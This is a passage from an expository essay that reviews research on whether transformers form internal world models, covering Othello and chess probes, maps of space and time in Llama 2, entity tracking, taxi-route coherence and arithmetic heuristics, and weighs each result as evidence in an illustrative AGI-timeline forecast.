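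Chess is a better test of whether the original finding depends on artificial data. Interventions had worked poorly on the Othello network that learned from human games, so it remained possible that only millions of random games produce a usable board. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in 16 million games that people had played online. The larger one had 50 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays at roughly 1300 on Elo, the standard rating scale for chess players. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn.

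Linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this internal board, Karvonen found a piece it was about to move, such as a white pawn on C2, and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. He then checked whether the network's next moves would be legal on a board without it. The edit raised the share of legal moves from about 41% to 92%. Without the edit, the illegal moves came mostly from the network still moving the missing piece. The effect was large but messier than in Othello, and the edit also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

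The chess network also estimated the players' skill, which the rules don't determine. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Estimating skill makes sense for a network that predicts people's moves, since strong and weak players choose different ones. Karvonen then averaged the activations over strong players' games, subtracted the average for weak players, and added the difference to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%.

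The network probably predicted more weak moves because random moves look like the work of weak players. Adding the skill vector made it predict the moves of better players. The gain was much smaller from the normal starting position (69.6% to 72.3%). For forecasting, this means a predictor's ordinary performance can understate its abilities.

Researchers have found similar structure in maze-solving transformers. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) reports that earlier attempts to edit the maze with linear probes had failed. The researchers instead used sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, and found features for individual connections in the maze. So an edit can fail because researchers chose the wrong direction, even if the network uses the state.

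In all these games, the moves determine the state exactly. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder case, where the network sees only the symbols produced by a source whose state is hidden. One example source repeats 0, 1 and a random digit that is either 0 or 1, and its hidden state is its position in this cycle. If someone starts watching at a random moment and sees a 1, there is a two-thirds chance that it was the fixed 1 and a one-third chance that it was the random digit. An ideal predictor updates these probabilities after every symbol.

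Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a different source with three hidden states. A linear function of its activations closely reproduced the ideal probabilities, even though these form an intricate fractal pattern when plotted. The pattern vanished when the researchers shuffled which probabilities were matched to which inputs. In another experiment, the activations distinguished states of belief that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead, so the network had encoded more than it needed to predict the next symbol. Because the evidence comes from regression, it shows that the probabilities can be decoded from the activations, but not that the network uses them.

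### From games to ordinary text

Othello has 64 squares, each of which is black, white or empty, and its rules involve no chance. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li's essay in The Gradient, points out that the board is a sufficient statistic, meaning that once you know the board, the earlier moves add no information about which moves can come next. Li writes that for real language models, researchers know at best a small part of the world model they would be looking for.

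Ordinary text rarely specifies the exact state of the world. "She put the keys in the drawer" leaves open which drawer, what else is in it and whether someone later took them out. A language model that tracked the situation would need something like Shai and colleagues' probabilities over an enormous number of possible states. Some early evidence suggests that this can happen in more natural settings. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports that a language model's activations tracked the probabilities of the values of a variable that researchers had hidden in natural-looking text. But the researchers chose the variable, so they knew what to look for.

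The training pressures also differ. Othello-GPT had only legal moves to learn, so it could devote a large part of its activations to the board. A general model also has to predict recipes, court judgments and computer code. Training pushes it to track chess positions only to the extent that doing so improves its predictions or is rewarded. The board-game results show that transformers can learn to track a state when the training data strongly favour it, but not how often ordinary training leads them to do so.

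### How general-purpose models play chess

General-purpose models have often played chess badly, although they were trained on far more writing about it than Karvonen's network was. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 of them against an opponent that moved at random. On each turn, a model could retrieve the board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move. Models that write out reasoning before they answer won 45.4% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%.

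Most of this gap has little to do with tracking a board, since the models could view it at any time. The models without written reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by repeatedly giving invalid commands or failing to move in time, compared with 24.4% for the reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting won all 30 of its games. Against a real chess program, o3 at its low setting reached an Elo rating of about 758, slightly above the average player on a popular chess site but far below a master.

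*ChessArena* (2025) separates illegal moves from answers in the wrong format. In blindfold games without a list of legal moves, o3 gave an illegal move 2.1% of the time and an unreadable answer 7.4% of the time. In the standard format, also without a list, its illegal moves fell to 1.6%, but more than half of its answers were unreadable. Counting every failed turn as a failure to understand chess would therefore badly misjudge o3. Other models had more trouble with the rules. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made illegal moves 8.7% of the time without a list and 0.3% with one.

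Performance is much worse in unusual positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested successive GPT models, up to GPT-5, on positions that ranged from familiar to unlike anything in ordinary games. In the most unfamiliar positions, every GPT model made illegal moves at least 70% of the time. Leela Chess Zero, a specialized chess program, made no illegal moves in any position. The GPT models' rate of illegal moves fell with each new version. These three studies predate the strongest models of late 2026, so they are better evidence about the trend than about what current systems can do.

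A comparison with Karvonen's network suggests that training matters more here than the transformer design. His network, with a tiny fraction of the parameters, almost never made an illegal move in games like those it was trained on. The comparison is inexact because nobody tested his network on the same unfamiliar positions.

Developers can also give a language model chess ability by attaching a chess program. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), a model called Queen reached 2697 Elo with a network from Leela Chess Zero built into it. Without that network, it was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The lower rating doesn't fairly measure how well the language model could have learned to play, because it had trained with the chess network in place.

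### How likely these results are if S is true or false

If the sufficiency hypothesis (S) is true, we would expect a transformer to be able to learn to track a simple board from 20 million games. If S is false, the likelihood of finding an editable board inside Othello-GPT depends on why S is false. If predicting tokens only ever produces surface statistics, such a board was unlikely. But S could also be false because models can't learn new jobs from a little experience or can't keep a long project on course, and neither problem would stop a network from learning Othello.

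Suppose, for illustration, that the Othello and chess-network results had a 95% chance of appearing if S is true, a 30% chance if S is false because of surface statistics, and a 90% chance if S is false for any other reason. Suppose also that a forecaster thinks that, if S is false, there is a 20% chance that surface statistics are the reason. The results then had a 78% chance of appearing if S is false, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 in favour of S. In the earlier example, this would raise the forecast for AGI by 2030 from 48% to about 51%.

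The results count much more strongly against the surface-statistics explanation itself, lowering its share of "not S" from 20% to 8%. A forecaster who had given it a 70% share would have had a better reason to change their forecast, from 48% to 56%. So the board-game results should matter most to people who doubted AGI because they thought next-token prediction could not produce an internal model at all.

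Poor chess by general-purpose models is weak evidence against S. Developers have little reason to train these models hard on chess, so illegal moves in strange positions were likely whether or not S is true. If the chance of such moves was 80% under S and 90% otherwise, the forecast would fall from 48% to 46%. The evidence would have been stronger if the rate of illegal moves had stayed the same from one GPT version to the next.

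## Space, time and situations in models trained on ordinary text

Researchers have looked inside models trained on ordinary text, rather than game moves, for representations of checkable facts, such as where cities are and when people died. Gurnee and Tegmark began this line of work in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), where they tried to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's Llama 2 family of language models.

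### A map and a timeline in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names, including Wikipedia's better-known places and New York Times headlines. They ran each name through the model, saved the activations at its last token, and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the place's coordinates or the date. Then they tested the regression on other names.

| Names | Number | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion | Error, 70 billion | Error, block held out |
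|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 26.2% | 43.3% |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 18.2% | 20.0% |

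R² is the share of the variation in the true answers that the predictions explain. A name's error is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own predicted position is. Random guessing would give an error of 50%.

The fit improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. It was better in larger models, and nonlinear probes improved it only a little. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference, so the model seems to retrieve this information whenever it reads a place name.

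The last column reports a test of whether the activations indicate only which country each place is in. If they did, the regression could learn each country's coordinates itself, and its predictions would look like a map even though the model had only a list of countries. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one country (or state, borough, century, decade or year) at a time when fitting the regression, then tested it on the missing block. The error hardly changed for dates but more than doubled for world places, where it still stayed well below 50%. The regression tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, and concede that a hierarchy of regional labels could produce the same result.

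### The co-occurrence objection

The names of nearby places tend to appear in the same sentences, and with the same words about food, weather and politics. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered rough maps from simple counts of which words appear together. One of them, by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, recovered the geography of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how well such statistics predict places and dates in Gurnee and Tegmark's data. It replaced Llama 2's activations with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Averaging the vectors for the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish one London from another, reached 0.79 for coordinates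 and 0.80 for year of death. On the same names, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored about 0.9 and 0.82.

Barenholtz also showed that R² is a poor measure of how well a model maps places. Guessing that each place is at the average position of the places in its country would give an R² of at least 0.96, higher than any Llama 2 model's. Within countries, Llama 2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, although static word vectors did much worse (0.06). When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method, including Llama 2, did worse than guessing the average position. The results for dates were slightly better. When whole periods were left out, Llama 2 still had an R² of 0.19, while the word vectors had one below zero.

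Llama 2's location predictions were more accurate than those from the Wikipedia word vectors. Half were within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the vectors. But richer word associations might account for much of the difference, and Barenholtz doesn't claim to have ruled out an internal model of the world.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why the maps appear. They assume that the probability of finding words i and j near each other is

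P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

where the distance is in space or time and C is some function of it. For example, how often two months appear together would depend only on how many months apart they are. Karkada and colleagues prove that simple word vectors trained on such text will arrange the months in a circle and the years along a rippling curve, and that a linear probe can read positions from these shapes. The same shapes appear in large language models. They even survive in word vectors after the removal of every sentence that mentions two months, because so many other words vary with the season.

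The proof makes a decodable map unsurprising, but the map can still represent the world. The word statistics have this structure because the world does, and a model could learn the map from them and then use it. Researchers can test whether the model uses the map through interventions.

### Do models use the map?

The evidence is better for dates than for places. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama 2 that tracked dates or locations. They gave the smallest model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed one time neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for all three works they tested, a song, a film and a book. Switching off a neuron that tracked location made the model worse at predicting climate types and the word "Europe", among other things. These effects make sense, but the tests cover a handful of neurons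 and examples.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, asked GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, which country a city was in, and edited its internal representation of the city's coordinates. Moving the activations towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it almost to zero. The researchers suggest that the model already had about as much spatial information as it could use. But large edits to activations can damage a network for other reasons, so the drop is weaker evidence that the model relies on these coordinates than it first appears.

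A more informative test is to give a city false coordinates and see whether the answer changes. Chen and colleagues gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. A classifier that read the country from GPT-Neo's last layer then scored South American countries higher and Asian countries lower, but its answer stayed the same. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the equivalent edit reliably changed the moves the network predicted.

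Editing activations works better for the layout of a described scene. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three directions in the activations that correspond to relations such as left, right, above and below. Pushing the activations along the "above" direction changed the model's answer as intended in all 100 cases. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that editing spatial information in the middle layers shifted a model's answers, but the information was weak (R² of at most 0.40), soon faded, and took different forms in different tasks.

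The most complete account of a spatial representation in a commercial model concerns the page rather than the world. Many documents break lines at a fixed width, so a model has to predict when a line will end. It receives tokens of varying length and never sees the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this:

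1. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens to get the number of characters so far in the line.
2. Attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.
3. Later layers compare the remaining room with the length of the next word the model is likely to produce.

In one example, the line had reached 42 characters, the limit was 50 and the next word was "aluminum", so Haiku predicted a line break. When the researchers replaced the activations for 42 with the average activations for a different count, they could change whether Haiku predicted a break. Removing the count made Haiku worse at predicting line breaks but affected little else.

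This is much stronger evidence that the model uses its representation than anyone has for the world map. It also shows that probes can be misleading. A linear probe read the character count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), but Haiku stores the count along a curve that twists through six dimensions, not along a straight line. The team made little progress with its first probes and interventions because it was looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. Chen and colleagues' weak results with Tokyo might have a similar cause.

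The findings about line breaks matter less for forecasting AGI timelines than the quality of their evidence suggests, because fixed-width text is common in training data and even tiny models learn to predict where its lines end.

### Keeping track of a story

The locations of cities are fixed, but most of what people read and do involves things that change. If someone takes the only key out of a box, a reader knows the box is empty without being told. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested this kind of inference with short stories in which characters moved objects between places, each followed by a question about where one of the objects was. The simplest story had one object and one place, and the hardest had four of each.

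When the 48 people in the study had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest ones they saw, which had three objects. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with about 70 billion parameters each, were almost always right at every level of difficulty. A model with only 410 million parameters matched people when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to right and wrong answers. Replacing the objects with made-up words or absurd items barely affected the models' performance, so they weren't just guessing from where things are usually kept, such as keys in drawers.

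The comparison somewhat favors the models, because people had 40 seconds to read a story and then answered from memory, while a transformer can retrieve any earlier word when it reaches the question.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of what was in seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and then asked about one box. If a model updated its record of the boxes after each instruction, a probe at the end should be able to read the contents of all seven. In CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model, such probes were right less than 30% of the time about objects the text had mentioned. Probes for the box being asked about were right nearly 90% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. The model seems to combine the relevant instructions all at once, after the question is asked.

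This shortcut can cause mistakes. When an instruction removes an object from a box, the model tags the object, and the tag makes the model less likely to name that object for any box, not just the one it was removed from. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, found that the model made them, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

So a language model can answer questions about a changing situation without keeping a running model of it, whereas the Othello networks did keep a running model of the board. But these experiments tested language models in a single forward pass, without letting them write out intermediate steps.

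### Language models as simulators

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as world models in Ha and Schmidhuber's sense, meaning predictors of what an action will do. An AI agent typed actions in a text environment, such as a simulated house or online shop, and a second model predicted the environment's response. The second model was either an existing model shown three examples or a small one, Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on tens of thousands of recorded sessions.

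| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

The percentages count only responses that match the real environment's exactly, so they understate accuracy where several wordings would do, as in TextWorld. The consistency ratio measures whether small errors build up. Agents attempted whole tasks inside the fine-tuned simulator, and the researchers replayed their actions in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the replayed actions succeeded as often as the agents did when working there directly.

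The simulator did best under the easiest conditions, in ALFWorld and SciWorld, where it received a full description of the starting state and the rules were fixed. It did worse in WebShop, where it had to invent search results without access to the products. When it was given real search results to start from, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator was trained on GPT-4o's sessions and was also unreliable with agents that behaved differently. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the ratio in WebShop was only 0.16.

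Even an imperfect simulator was useful. In WebShop, an agent can't undo a purchase, so the researchers let agents preview the simulated result before paying. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33% with up to two previews, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 61% to 65% with up to four.

### Spatial reasoning in 2026

Tests from early 2026 found large gaps between models and people. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) gave models written descriptions of scenes, so errors in reading images couldn't explain their mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 59% overall, compared with 27% for random answers. No model scored above 8.4% on the part that asked for a map of the scene. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a visualization task where people had scored about 79%. The best model in the original study, a year or so earlier,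 had scored 36%.

Newer models have closed some of these gaps. Epoch AI, a research organization, asks models to find the mistake in a photograph of badly assembled IKEA furniture. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026), the best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to about 80% in September 2026. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs, which is close to a direct test of building a map. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as the human score, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

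Current models still do poorly on other tests. In one from Princeton, a model sees four photographs of rooms and has to pick out the one that shows a different space. *普林斯顿大学推出 SSoN 空间智能基准* (杨, 2026) reports that people get 83.3% right, the best model gets 39.7%, and most models do worse than random guessing. Models did better when they were told exactly where the camera was, but they still got fewer than half right. Fine-tuning on the task nearly doubled accuracy, even on rooms that weren't in the training data. In a test from Zhejiang University, models have to make spatial predictions, and the best of 21 models scored 58.0%, according to 雷峰网's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大？*.

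Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of mistakes that models make. When asked whether two more books would fit on a library shelf with visible gaps, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all wrongly answered no on each of three attempts. Elorian picked these examples because the models failed them, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

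Most of these tests use photographs, and a model that misjudges a photograph may still reason well about space when given an accurate description. The early 2026 results on written scenes are harder to dismiss for this reason, but the models tested are now several versions old.

### What to expect if S is true or false

Word counts already contain a rough map of the world, so a linear probe was almost certain to find one in a language model whether or not the sufficiency hypothesis (S) is true. The finding should therefore barely change an AGI forecast. Anyone who changed their forecast a lot in 2023 because Llama 2 "has a map of the world" should reverse most of that change.

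An edit that moved Tokyo to Argentina in a current model and consistently changed its answers about seasons, time zones and flight times would be more informative. That result would be very unlikely if models had only word associations, but like the Othello results, it would provide little evidence about the other ways S could be false.

The results on stories and simulators are evidence against the same surface-statistics view that the board-game results had already weakened, so a forecaster who has updated on Othello should update only a little more. CodeLlama's reliance on seeing the question first would be a problem for S if full systems couldn't work around it, but they can take notes. The simulator's poor performance on online shopping was also likely under both hypotheses, and agents that work on real websites don't have to invent the search results.

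The spatial tests bear more directly on S because they cover recent systems and measure what those systems can do. Suppose a rise like the one on the furniture test had a 60% chance of happening within a year if S is true and a 40% chance if it is false. In the running example, this would raise the forecast for AGI by 2030 from 48% to 53%. Suppose also that current models were 80% likely to fail some new spatial test if S is true and 90% likely if it is false. If the two results are independent given S, the forecast after both is 52%. Even these changes are probably too large, because people tend to publicize the tests with the biggest jumps and the widest gaps.

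The Princeton test would become good evidence against S if scores were still near 40% after another year or two of new models, especially if developers had tried to raise them. The gains from fine-tuning make that unlikely, but they don't show whether a model trained to match photographs of rooms also gets better at reading floor plans or packing a van. That kind of transfer matters more for AGI than the score on any one test.

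## Whether the internal model is coherent and carries over to new tasks

An internal map is most useful when something unexpected happens. If a road closes, a driver who knows the town can find another way, while one who has only memorized routes may be stuck. Tests of whether networks' internal models are coherent enough to handle such changes, and whether they transfer to other tasks, have had mixed results.

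### Taxi routes in Manhattan

To test coherence, Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned records of Manhattan taxi rides into routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random routes. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. The first transformer produced the shortest route 97% of the time when given a start and destination that were not paired in its training data.

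Legal turns alone are weak evidence that a network has a map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board. Two different positions may allow the same moves for a long time before a column fills up in one but not the other.

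Their two measures therefore compare whole sequences of turns. The first, sequence compression, tests whether a network treats routes to the same place alike. If two taxis with the same destination leave from the same corner, and one drives a block east and then a block north while the other drives north and then east, they end up at the same corner. Every continuation that is legal for one is then legal for the other. The network counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each turn in it a probability above 1%, and it passes if it allows the same continuations after both routes. The score is the share of such pairs that it passes.

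The second measure, sequence distinction, tests whether the network tells different places apart. Suppose two taxis are at different corners and can both drive north, but the second taxi's street ends after two blocks. "North, north, north" is then legal only for the first. For routes s₁ and s₂ that lead to different places, the measure looks at the shortest continuations that are legal after s₁ but not after s₂:

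recall = the share of these continuations that the network allows after s₁ but not after s₂

precision = the share of the differences in the network's own output that are real differences between the two places

The researchers also tested detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network then had to continue to the destination.

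| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid trips, no detours | 1% chance of detour per turn | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Compression is a strict test because a single disagreement fails a pair. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a disagreement. The first network's score of 0.10 therefore means that its predictions disagreed at least once for about nine in ten pairs, but the differences may have been small.

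The detour results show that the problem is real, since they don't depend on any such threshold. The first network's training routes averaged about 40 tokens. At that length, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of trips, and about a third of trips failed. So the network probably failed on almost every trip with even one detour. It had trained only on shortest routes, but a coherent map would have let it recover.

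The network trained on random routes did much better, with 97% of its trips valid even when each turn had a 50% chance of a detour. MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) obscures this difference by reporting that detours made all the navigation models fail. It also quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets cut accuracy to 67%, but in the published experiment the detours were single forced turns and no street stayed closed.

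Still, the network trained on random routes didn't have an accurate map. The researchers reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 of its trips, using an algorithm that added a false street only when a trip didn't fit the real streets. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct trips at the network's error rate. The map from those trips looked much more like Manhattan. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa describes the model as giving one map when he turns right and a completely different one when he turns left.

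The result was better in Othello, where the copy of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored well on both measures and played almost perfectly after forced moves. The copy trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as the researchers forced a move. In both domains, the networks trained on more varied data were more coherent. Random players make bad moves as well as good ones, so their games cover more of what the rules allow.

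Vafa, Chen and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best compression score, 0.53.

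### Bags of heuristics

One explanation for incoherence is that a network's apparent model of the world is a bag of heuristics, many local rules of thumb that together give mostly right answers. In 2024, researchers found evidence of such rules in the neurons of Othello-GPT. In plain words, one neuron's rule is "If someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved."

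The rule makes some sense, because a disc played on A4 captures opposing discs on B4 and C4 if the same player holds D4. But it doesn't depend on who owns any of these discs, so it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct. It also applies only to these squares, so the same pattern one row down would need a different neuron, whereas a person who knows the rules of Othello can apply them anywhere on the board.

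The researchers found similar specialization in how the network chooses moves. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, and neurons in three of the later layers detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers slightly lowered the probability of the corresponding move and barely affected the others. The researchers thought a bag of heuristics was the best explanation, but couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm.

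Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found much the same in general-purpose models doing arithmetic. Their main example was Llama3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, answering "226 − 68 =" in a single pass:

1. Attention heads copy information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the last position.
2. Neurons in the later layers respond to patterns in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and others respond when the first number is even.
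3. Each active neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. The answer 158 fits many of the patterns, so it ends up with the highest score.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for nearly all of the model's performance. Of these neurons, 91% matched a recognizable rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule cut accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other sums. More rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they pushed less strongly toward the right answer.

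Other researchers have found compact algorithms for arithmetic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, then adds the angles with formulas such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

A network trained only on addition adds by rotating around several circles at once, each at a different speed. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models trained on general text also add with a "Clock" algorithm.

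This work and Nikankin and colleagues' study both examined GPT-J, so their different conclusions don't simply reflect different models. The conclusions may partly describe the same thing at different scales. A circle that repeats every ten numbers records the last digit, so a neuron that reads from it would appear to follow a rule about last digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such repeating features, but argue that these features explain only part of how models do arithmetic.

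The same problem of scale affects the interpretation of Othello-GPT. Examining a standard electronic adding circuit one component at a time reveals only simple local checks, although together they carry out an exact algorithm. Othello-GPT also has only eight layers to work out the result of up to 60 moves, and it can't use the finished result for one position when computing the next. Applying many local rules in parallel might therefore be close to the best it can do.

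People use heuristics too. Someone subtracting 68 from 226 in their head may notice that the answer is around 160 and must end in 8, which leaves 158. Some researchers argue that networks generalize by combining such rules in ways that never occurred in training, and that a large enough collection of rules is all a capable system needs. Othello-GPT supports this view to some extent, since it passes the coherence tests even if its internal representation of the board consists of local rules.

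The reply works less well when problems can grow without limit. Rules about numbers up to 1,000 don't help much with 30-digit numbers, whereas a child who has learned column subtraction can subtract numbers of any length. But people do long subtractions on paper, and a language model can also write out the steps. Nikankin and colleagues tested only single-pass answers. They suggested that improving models' mathematics might require fundamental changes to training and architectures, but transformers have since become much better at it, helped by written reasoning and tools.

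### Fine-tuning as a test of transfer

A network might pass every coherence test on its original task and still be unable to use what it learned for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues test for this with an "inductive bias probe", which examines a network's inductive bias, or how it tends to extrapolate from a small amount of data. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's activations.

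Their simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions. The network's training data are lists of moves: left, right or stay. Starting from position 1, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both lead to position 2. The researchers proceed as follows:

1. They give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and make a dataset of 100 lists of moves with the label of the final position.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network to predict these labels.
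3. They record its predictions for other lists of moves.
4. They repeat the process for 100 datasets with different labels.

If the network extrapolates from the walker's position, it should give "right, right, left" and "stay, right" the same label every time. It should also treat lists that lead to different positions differently, at least in some datasets. Write m_D(x) for the prediction on input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) for the true state. The two scores are then

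R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

where the probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. Both are necessary, because a network that gave every input the same label would get a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. In the results below, the researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

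| Network | Five positions, R-IB | Five positions, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random weights before fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, already trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, already trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running memory after each token, did much better than the transformer at tracking the walker. In Othello, learning to predict moves didn't improve the transformer's R-IB and made its D-IB worse, although its top-ranked moves were legal 99.9% of the time.

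Vafa, Chang and colleagues found a partial explanation. Different Othello boards can have the same legal next moves, and the networks were more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the full board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Its original training had rewarded it only for predicting legal moves.

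The Othello scores probably make transfer look worse than it is. Because the labels are random, two boards that differ by one disc often have opposite labels. A network that represents every square accurately might still treat such boards alike and score lower on D-IB. The inputs were also narrow, since they all came from 210 openings that use the same ten moves in different orders.

The same researchers also fine-tuned the networks on more natural questions about the board. The transformer that had learned to predict moves could tell which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random weights. It could tell whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half 97% of the time, compared with 86%, so something useful clearly did transfer. Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe also tended to do better on these questions, with correlations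 from about 0.5 to 0.97.

### Planets without gravity

The orbit experiment is a more striking failure of transfer. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go next were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which should follow Newton's law:

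F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. To find out what law the network's answers implied, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all.

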